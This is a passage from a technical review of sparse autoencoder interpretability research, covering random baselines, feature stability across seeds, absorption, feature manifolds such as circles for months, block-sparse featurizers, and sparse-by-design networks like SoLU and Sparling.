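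Their own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activation vectors with labelled examples. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Much of the information the probes used was already available from the words themselves.

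A network with all its weights randomised is an easy control to beat, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. It tests whether a result depends on training at all. A control that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the other weights tests whether the later layers add anything to those embeddings.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same to the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the paper's summary, baselines scored 0.87 on description accuracy, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

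The near-ties come mostly from the soft-frozen baseline, whose directions start out random but can still change a lot in training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that start. That is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines did clearly worse on some tests. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE and 79% for a soft-frozen one. In the fact-editing test, they scored about 0.57–0.63, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE.

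The concept-finding result is harder to dismiss. With the decoder frozen, the best single feature identified concepts such as a text's topic or language with 70% accuracy, the same as in the trained SAE. There are tens of thousands of features to choose from, so for almost any concept, some will track it by chance.

### Do two SAEs find the same features?

Researchers partially test whether SAEs find a model's true features by comparing SAEs that start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of two such SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. By this standard, two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones on Llama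 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another SAE was unrelated. So any single SAE misses features that people could interpret.

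Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. When they used ten times more training data than in the main experiment, about 8% were still unstable.

Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. "Phrase" was more common for stable features, appearing in 32.0% of their descriptions and 4.1% of those of unstable features.

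Unstable features aren't just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE, even though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but each learned feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and nothing in an SAE's training favors the true set. We would also expect this instability if some features are inherently multi-dimensional.

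The design of the SAE had a large effect on stability.

| SAE design on GPT-2 | Average L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design was also the least accurate at reconstruction. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, the same kind of SAE recovered none of the true features, so stability doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is right.

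A higher L0 reduces agreement. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active entries, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. It also reports that researchers can use a single SAE to partly predict which features are stable, without training several.

Stability, unlike description scores, distinguished trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although the descriptions could still score highly. This is probably the best evidence that SAEs on trained models pick up something the models learned in training. But a model may never use a feature that every SAE finds, so stability is best combined with tests that remove or change the feature.

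### Testing hundreds of features at once

If none of a dictionary's 32,000 entries had anything to do with positive sentiment, testing each one at the usual 5% significance threshold would still produce about 1,600 false matches.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method to limit such false discoveries. For each feature, the method generates a "knockoff", an artificial variable that correlates with the other features as the original does but carries no extra information about the labels. A classifier then receives both versions, and the feature's score is the original's weight minus the knockoff's. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of large negative scores gives a rough estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance.

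The test covered the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. It selected 129 of them (about 25%) at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so we would expect about 13 of the 129 to be mistakes.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature for commas may be real without helping to classify film reviews, and the test can also miss relevant features with small effects. The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, while SAE scores are never negative and are mostly zero. The method is a sensible way to choose features for a particular task, but it can't measure what share of a dictionary is real.

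### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE might have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas, full stops and brackets. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found that some features of a larger SAE contain information that the smaller SAE lacks, while the rest describe the same information more sparsely.

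Splitting means that the number of features in a dictionary depends on the size its designer chose. This makes it hard to treat the entries of any one dictionary as the model's basic units. It isn't necessarily a defect, though, since people also use both "dog" and "spaniel".

Absorption is a worse problem, because it makes a general feature misleading. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and "snake" along a direction n, both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the two words, "sun" has the activation vector s, and "snake" has s + n. The obvious dictionary has one entry along s and another along n, so "snake" needs two active entries.

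Now replace the second entry with one along (s + n)/√2, which includes the first letter.

| Word | Entries along s and n | Entries along s and (s + n)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S entry = 1 | S entry = 1 |
| "snake" | S entry = 1, snake entry = 1 (L0 = 2, L1 = 2) | Snake entry = 1.41 (L0 = 1, L1 = 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but training favours the second because it is sparser. The encoder can easily produce this sparser code if the S entry takes the dot product of the input with s − n, which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake".

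A researcher who examines the S entry will see a long list of words that begin with S and will reasonably label it "starts with S", but the entry does not activate on "snake". If 80 of every 1,000 words start with S and two of those are "snake", the entry misses only those two. If the same happens to every common S-word, it may miss most of the 80. This could also happen to a more important feature, such as a general one for deception. Someone monitoring that feature would then miss any kind of deception that has its own entry.

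Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case with "starts with L" and "lion", which they credit to a 2024 paper by David Chanin and colleagues. They doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs disagree, because longer training worsens absorption but improves agreement.

In this example, one feature always implies the other, because every "snake" starts with S. Weaker correlations can also corrupt a dictionary if L0 is too low. Suppose feature a is always on, feature b is on half the time, and the SAE can use only one entry. An entry along a alone leaves a squared error of 0 when b is off and 1 when b is on, which averages 0.5. Using a + ½b every time leaves an error of 0.25 in both cases, so the SAE reconstructs better with an entry that matches neither feature.

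Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in a toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE limited to five active entries learned mixed features and had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Most papers compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0, which here would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with opposite signs, so an entry for French poetry could include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

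They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Raising it has drawbacks, because too high an L0 also mixed features in their toy models, and in real models, SAEs with more active entries agree less across seeds. A low L0 also can't be the only problem, because the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data had exactly the right L0 and still missed most of the features.

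### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's output never exactly matches the activation vector, and the missing part can greatly affect the model's performance. Researchers often report "loss recovered", which compares the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces the vector with the increase when zeros replace it. For example, if a model's loss is 2 and rises to 12 with zeros but only to 2.5 with the SAE, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. This percentage is high partly because the model doesn't work at all with zeros, and a loss of 2.5 might be typical of a far smaller model.

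The best result Bushnaq knew of in 2024 was OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, and inserting it at a single layer reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several SAEs. Using neurons instead avoids this loss, and Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits of similar size.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, attribute part of the error to broad training data, which leads an SAE with a fixed number of entries to use them for frequent, generic patterns. They therefore trained SAEs only on medical text, so that the entries could represent medical concepts. This may help someone who studies one subject, but it means that no single dictionary covers everything the model does.

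Some information may also be a poor fit for any sparse code. SAEs usually contain some features that are active on 10–50% of tokens, and many researchers suspected that these dense features were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions covered by the dense features from the model's activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, the new SAE learned dense features again. So the dense features reflect something in the activation vectors rather than an artefact of training.

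Most of the densest features came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This makes sense if each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. SAE scores can't be negative, so the dictionary needs one entry for each sign, and one of the two is active most of the time.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six classes. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, or affect how confident the model is. The letter features also show splitting, with one feature for words beginning with "C" active on 14% of tokens and another for "Cu" active on 0.6%.

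The strangest class of features seems to change meaning from text to text, so any fixed label for one would be wrong. In one document, a pair of these features tracked facts about a casino and the search for its buyer. In another, the same pair tracked healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers strengthened such a feature, the model's writing moved towards whatever the feature had stood for in that document. A judge model given examples from the same document nearly always identified which of the two topics the new text matched. Given examples from other documents, it couldn't identify the topic in 53–80% of cases.

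Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are messy sums of sparse ones. But the position features are good evidence that language models represent some information densely, so a method that penalises activity will tend to describe that information badly.

### SAEs against simpler methods

A practical test of a dictionary is whether it helps with a task. To detect harmful requests, for example, one could use an SAE feature that responds to them or train an ordinary probe on labelled examples. To change a model's behaviour, one could strengthen a feature or simply change the prompt.

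The results have been disappointing. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Wu and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues in which SAEs underperformed on practical tasks, and work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAEs generalised poorly. In their own 2026 comparison, a dictionary of random directions could match a learned one at picking out a concept with a single feature. They also used a fact-editing test, where the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. A fully learned dictionary helped, but a soft-frozen one did just as well.

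Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute some of the poor results from SAEs to a badly chosen L0. In Gemma-2-2B, their method for choosing L0 selected roughly the value at which SAE features were best at detecting concepts. Choosing L0 this way could narrow the gap between SAEs and ordinary probes, though the result doesn't show that SAEs would overtake them.

To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

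Paulo and Belrose give up the claim that there is one true list of features, and treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space. Nanda took a similar position in the exchange with Bushnaq, guessing that SAEs could be useful despite the lost compute and that researchers should judge them by what they help people do. This standard is reasonable, but it makes SAEs' weak results on practical tasks count more against them.

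The strongest reply is that probes and SAEs do different jobs. A probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and collected examples of. An SAE needs no labels, so it can draw attention to something nobody was looking for, which researchers can then check by other means. Losing to a probe on a known concept is therefore only weak evidence against using SAEs for discovery. A fair test would compare how many surprising and correct findings people make with a trained SAE and with one whose directions are frozen at random.

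## Structure that single sparse directions miss

An SAE treats every feature as one direction with a strength. This suits a property such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", which can be absent, weak or strong. It suits the days of the week less well, because Tuesday isn't a stronger version of Monday, and Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Several groups now argue that models represent many variables as circles, curves or small subspaces, and that a dictionary of single directions breaks these into pieces.

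### Circles for days and months

The best-known circles come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE entries with similar directions, reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, separate groups placed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. The larger Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

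Engels and colleagues proposed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature, such as a circle, can be reduced to simpler features. It is reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates aren't independent, because on a circle of radius 1 a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0, and both are nonzero at most points. Real activations fit these definitions only loosely, so the team scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how irreducible they looked. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

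A model can represent the days of the week on a circle without using the circle to answer questions about them. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", about as many as expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the point on the circle from one day or month to another and set the rest of that token's vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. Mistral also placed "very early" on a given day closer to the day before, so positions between the days have meaning, which is hard to explain if the days are seven unrelated features.

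Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the basic units of computation in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Llama-3.1-8B, casts doubt on this. If the model found the month six months after August by rotating around the circle of months, the layer that combines the two inputs should contain that circle. At the position where the model gives its answer, layer 18 combines the inputs, but the circle appears only in layers 22–25. Layer 18 instead adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model output "February".

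The addition also uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The circle of months represents the input before the addition and the answer after it, which fits the earlier interventions, but the addition doesn't use that circle. We therefore can't tell which algorithm the model runs just by finding a shape in its activations.

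### A curve that counts characters

In the character-counting study, the shape does take part in the computation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, although its input is a sequence of tokens rather than characters. The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activation vectors at each character count.

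The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface like this a manifold. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the vector with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. Removing those six dimensions greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break.

A single direction would be a poor way to store the count. To keep neighbouring counts equally far apart, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. The count would also be hard to compare with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors through their dot product, and if each vector held only one number, the product would keep growing as the line filled up. If the counts and widths lie on curves, the head can rotate one curve against the other so that the dot product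 peaks when the count is just below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with different offsets, and together these heads estimate how many characters remain.

The same curve also has a sparse description. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten tracked the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Usually two were active at once, and the ten together closely reproduced the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as dual. They discovered the mechanism through the features, but call the resulting fragmentation a "complexity tax" on whoever has to interpret it. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, also found features with hill-shaped responses, and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

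### Twelve months in a dictionary

A small example with the twelve months spaced evenly around a circle shows why SAEs split such shapes. Because SAE scores can't be negative, a dictionary needs four entries to cover both directions along the two axes. These four reconstruct every month exactly, but eight of the months need two active entries. A larger dictionary with entries spaced evenly around the circle gives a sparser code and still reconstructs every month exactly.

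| Entries on the circle | Average active entries (L0) | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training therefore favours twelve entries, one per month. The encoder can easily produce this code because a month's dot product is 1 with its own direction and 0.87 with a neighbour's, so subtracting 0.87 and rescaling leaves only the right entry active. Researchers call this tiling. Each entry is sparse and easy to label, but the position in the year is spread over all twelve, and the list of active entries doesn't show that December is next to January.

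If the circle contained every date instead of only twelve points, having more than twelve entries would help. A date halfway between two neighboring entries has an L1 of 1.035 with twelve entries, and with 24 the worst case falls to 1.009. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on a plain circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of entries divided the circle into shorter arcs.

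Those entries could have represented other features. Suppose a circle appears on one token in 100, and one more entry for it would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.01. That reduces the average loss by 0.0001 per token. Now suppose a new feature appears once in 100,000 tokens, and missing it adds 1 to the loss there. An entry for that feature reduces the average loss by at most 0.00001, so the SAE lowers the loss more by using the entry to divide the circle more finely. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold took up so many entries that an SAE with 100 million of them learned only 3 million features.

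It is unclear whether real SAEs waste entries on this scale, and one of the paper's results suggests they don't. When points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss soon levelled off. Points on the circles in GPT-2 also vary in distance from the centre, so the worst case may be rare.

### The geometry each SAE design assumes

Tiling is one case of a more general problem. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder's form determines which concepts a single entry can pick out. A ReLU or JumpReLU entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only a concept that such a boundary separates from all the others. A top-k entry is active only if its value is among the k largest, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. But top-k gives every input the same number of active entries,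 as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

Two experiments tested these limits on artificial clusters that stood for concepts. In the first, some two-dimensional clusters lay near the origin, where no straight line could separate one from the rest. The best entries in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored at most 0.5 at detecting such a cluster, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, but they scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate. In the second, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no single k suited them all.

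Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, an SAE that scores an input by its distance from learned points and lets the number of active entries vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. Its best entries also matched concepts better than those of the other designs, both for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and for object classes in the image network DINOv2. However, these concepts are all mutually exclusive. For example, a word in the grammar can't be both a noun and a verb. SpaDE's scores for an input always add up to 1, which suits such concepts but may work less well when an input combines unrelated ones. SpaDE also tiles, so it wouldn't recover the circle of months as a whole.

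In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if one small group of entries is enough to reconstruct every point on it. It shatters the manifold if different regions use almost entirely different entries, as with the twelve months. It dilutes the manifold if many overlapping entries are active and no small group is enough. On artificial data with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, top-k SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active entries. They shattered the shapes with fewer active entries and diluted them with more.

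The team then trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens, and examined manifolds for variables such as days, years, colours and temperature. Averaged over designs and manifolds, reconstruction kept improving as features were added to the group, until it had many more features than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of years, most SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the final digit, and the final-digit features were active every ten years.

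Dilution may be one reason why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different features. It could also explain why strengthening one feature often steers a model badly. For example, if a model represents the months as points on a circle, a straight line from March to September passes through the centre, where there is no month.

Researchers can try to regroup the features that together represent one structure, but grouping them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, is unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping the top three features for each of colours, days and temperature, and this method failed to separate the three sets. Methods based on patterns of joint activity worked much better. One was a statistical model that treats "never active together" as evidence of a connection, which makes sense for a tiled circle because only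 one or two of its features are active at a time. The same method found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping a workaround, because many features mix several things.

### Block-sparse featurizers

The alternative is to give the dictionary larger parts. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions each. For every input, the encoder gives a block b numbers, which may be negative, and the block's strength is the length of that list:

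strength = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_b²).

Only the k strongest blocks stay active, and each keeps all its numbers. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes this selection as sparse across concepts and dense within each one. One block with b = 2 is enough to represent the twelve months. Its strength is 1 for every month, which indicates that a month is present, and the angle of its two numbers identifies the month. Rotating the axes inside the block changes the numbers but not the strength, so the block's basis is arbitrary and the subspace is the meaningful unit.

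Fel and colleagues built three versions of the method. The first learns its encoder and decoder separately. The second, called "Grassmannian", uses the same directions for both and keeps those within a block at right angles. The third replaces the fixed k with a penalty on the blocks' strengths. On artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as points, circles and spheres, the blocks reconstructed 93–97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a top-k SAE. The data was generated by the process the method assumes, so this result shows that the method works when its assumption holds.

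The comparison on real activations used DINOv3, a large image network. Bigger blocks always reconstruct better, so the researchers compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to record an activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label selects several directions. With four directions per block, choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing the same number of directions individually (64 of 32,768) takes about 664 bits. However, blocks may include numbers that aren't needed to describe the vector.

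Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions in the Grassmannian version, and these were shorter than the descriptions from single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The preference for blocks was weaker in the version with a separate encoder and decoder, where the best size was between one and three dimensions. Description length changed little near the best size, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in any exact block size.

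The conclusion that concepts in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional is less secure. It is based on the stable rank, which gives most weight to a block's strongest dimensions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions had a stable rank of about 3. The same study also measured the effective rank, and by that measure the first two versions used about two-thirds of the available dimensions, or around ten. A concept might vary strongly in three dimensions and weakly in several more.

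The clearest example in a real network comes from the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Individual neurons respond to curves at particular angles, and SAE entries divide the angles even more finely. But a single Grassmannian block was active for curves at every angle and arranged them in a closed loop. Part of its variance repeated every 180 degrees, which would explain why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Cammarata, who helped discover the detectors and later defended single neurons as the interpretable units, co-wrote the paper. That defense is compatible with the block result if each neuron responds to one part of a shared loop, but then a full list of neuron labels could still omit the variable the neurons share.

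Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun to test blocks against a variable with a known value. One block's strength followed the amount of light on the object, regardless of the object, and another followed the shadows. But brightness is a single quantity, so an ordinary feature could in principle track it too. The best blocks detected classes better than the best single directions at every sparsity level. When the team moved through blocks in the image generator SDXL, the pictures of pretzels, hats and coffee changed but remained recognisable.

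Most of this evidence comes from images. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops a related design for language models, with a penalty that shrinks each block to the number of dimensions it needs. The paper also proves that one block can hold an entire feature. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks alone will fit language poorly, because words come in sequence.

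### Structure over time

An ordinary SAE processes each token's activation vector separately. Its loss is a sum over tokens, which amounts to assuming that the features active on one token are independent of those active on the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that language model activations fit this assumption badly. The previous 500 activation vectors could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, whereas 500 random vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22%. The activations also occupied more dimensions as a passage went on, so a fixed L0 that suits the first sentence may be too low for the tenth.

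Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits each activation vector into two parts. An attention step builds the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens, with no limit on how many features are active. A standard sparse code describes the rest, which the earlier tokens don't predict. Trained on Gemma-2-2B activations from a billion tokens, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the best ordinary SAE in the comparison. The predictable part accounted for about 80% of the reconstruction's size, but the sparse part explained most of the variation from token to token.

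The two parts carried different information. In stories, the predictable codes were similar for tokens from the same event and changed at the boundaries between events, while SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the word itself. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predictable codes reflected the correct reading and the SAE codes reflected the misleading one. Smoothness alone is weak evidence for the method, because an average over earlier tokens changes slowly almost by construction. The results on event boundaries and sentence structure are more convincing, although GPT-5 wrote both test sets and each had only about 50 examples.

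### Few active things, several directions each

Block sparsity still assumes that only a few features are active at once, but it lets each feature occupy a block of several dimensions instead of a single direction. Engels and colleagues restate superposition in this form, as many low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only a few active on any input. An SAE is then roughly the special case in which every block has size one.

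Using blocks instead of single directions makes sparsity harder to measure. A single block as wide as the layer would describe every activation vector with one active block and explain nothing, so counting active blocks means little unless the measure also penalizes their size. Description length does this, but the result then depends on the accuracy required. The results on temporal structure challenge the sparsity principle more, because Temporal Feature Analysis gives up sparsity for everything the context predicts and keeps it only for what each new token adds.

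## Networks built to be sparse: does interpretability follow?

In most of the trained networks discussed so far, any sparsity arose without being imposed, so it is hard to tell whether sparsity makes a network's parts understandable. A better test is to impose sparsity on a network and compare it with a dense one that performs the same task.

A sparsity constraint might make a network easier to interpret by shrinking the circuit it uses for each task, or by giving its neurons and weights clearer meanings. One can happen without the other, since a circuit of ten neurons is small even if nobody can say what any of them does. The constraint might also move the complicated part of the computation somewhere researchers don't examine, and they could easily mistake this for success.

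### SoLU: clearer neurons, hidden features

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's sums into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives much larger shares to larger sums. SoLU multiplies each sum by its share. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long. A feature on a single neuron therefore keeps almost all of its size, while one spread over several neurons shrinks.

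Members of the team then rated neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

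On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU removed this performance loss, but it can also undo SoLU's effect. Layer normalization rescales every vector to a standard size, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk tenfold. One researcher sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before.

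This check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU hid some features instead of removing them. The raters would have missed such features because they looked only at strong activations before normalization. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about this way of rating neurons, especially for designs that encourage strong activations to look clean. They also saw the recovered performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, but it could have another explanation, since they originally added the normalization to make training easier.

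### A hard limit on active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ruled this out by setting weak activations to exactly zero. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. Another language model described 100 of the neurons, then used each description to distinguish ten text excerpts that activated the neuron from ten that did not.

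| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The dense model of the same width did much worse than the sparse one, so the gain comes from sparsity rather than from extra neurons. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the smaller dense model. These scores would be more convincing if compared with those of an untrained network with the same sparsity limit, because descriptions of SAE features can score well even on random networks.

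The sparse model also had small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". In 14 of 15 other examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons met the same 95% threshold, and the median size was 12. The children's stories contain only simple ideas, so circuits for more abstract reasoning could be much larger.

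Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated functions. For example, one dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that promoted body parts after "own" with another that promoted time expressions after "upon". Compressing a sparse computation can therefore produce polysemantic neurons. But the dense layer had to reproduce an existing computation. A model trained from scratch at that width might learn broader features instead, as Cammarata's ten-neuron image layer did.

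The sparse layer is also a good test for SAEs, because each of its outputs is a sum of eight known vectors. An SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity learned directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to those vectors. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, scored 0.709.

### SPARLING: checking units against the truth

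A part that looks meaningful may not match anything in the data. Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, compared a sparse code with a dense autoencoder on 1,000 images of charts and graphs. For one image patch, the sparse code used 5 of its 128 elements, while the autoencoder used all 128. They measured how selective the elements were but judged by eye whether people could interpret them.

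*Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) avoided this problem by using artificial tasks with known latent variables. In one task, the network receives a noisy image of 100 by 100 pixels with three to six digits in a rough circle, and must list the digits counterclockwise, starting with the smallest. The training data include neither the digits' positions nor examples of isolated digits. An intermediate layer has ten channels at each pixel, or 100,000 numbers, but an ideal solution would activate only one number per digit, about 4.5 per image on average.

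The intermediate layer subtracts a threshold from each number and sets negative results to zero. Imposing the final sparsity from the start leaves the network with too little signal to learn from. The algorithm therefore lowers the permitted share of active numbers in stages, by a quarter whenever accuracy passes a target.

Gupta and colleagues prove that a network with a low error on the whole task must also have a low error on the hidden variables, under certain assumptions. Each hidden variable must depend only on a small region of the input, and these regions must be well separated. The variables must contain everything relevant to the answer, and each type of variable must sometimes affect the answer. The learned layer must also be exactly as sparse as the true one.

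They tested the method on this task, on converting images of formulas into LaTeX code, and on transcribing spoken digits. The average rates of false detections, missed items and confusions between types were below 10%, except that in the formulas the network often missed parentheses, plus signs and fraction bars, which it could infer from the other symbols. This agrees with the theorem, which doesn't cover variables the network can ignore.

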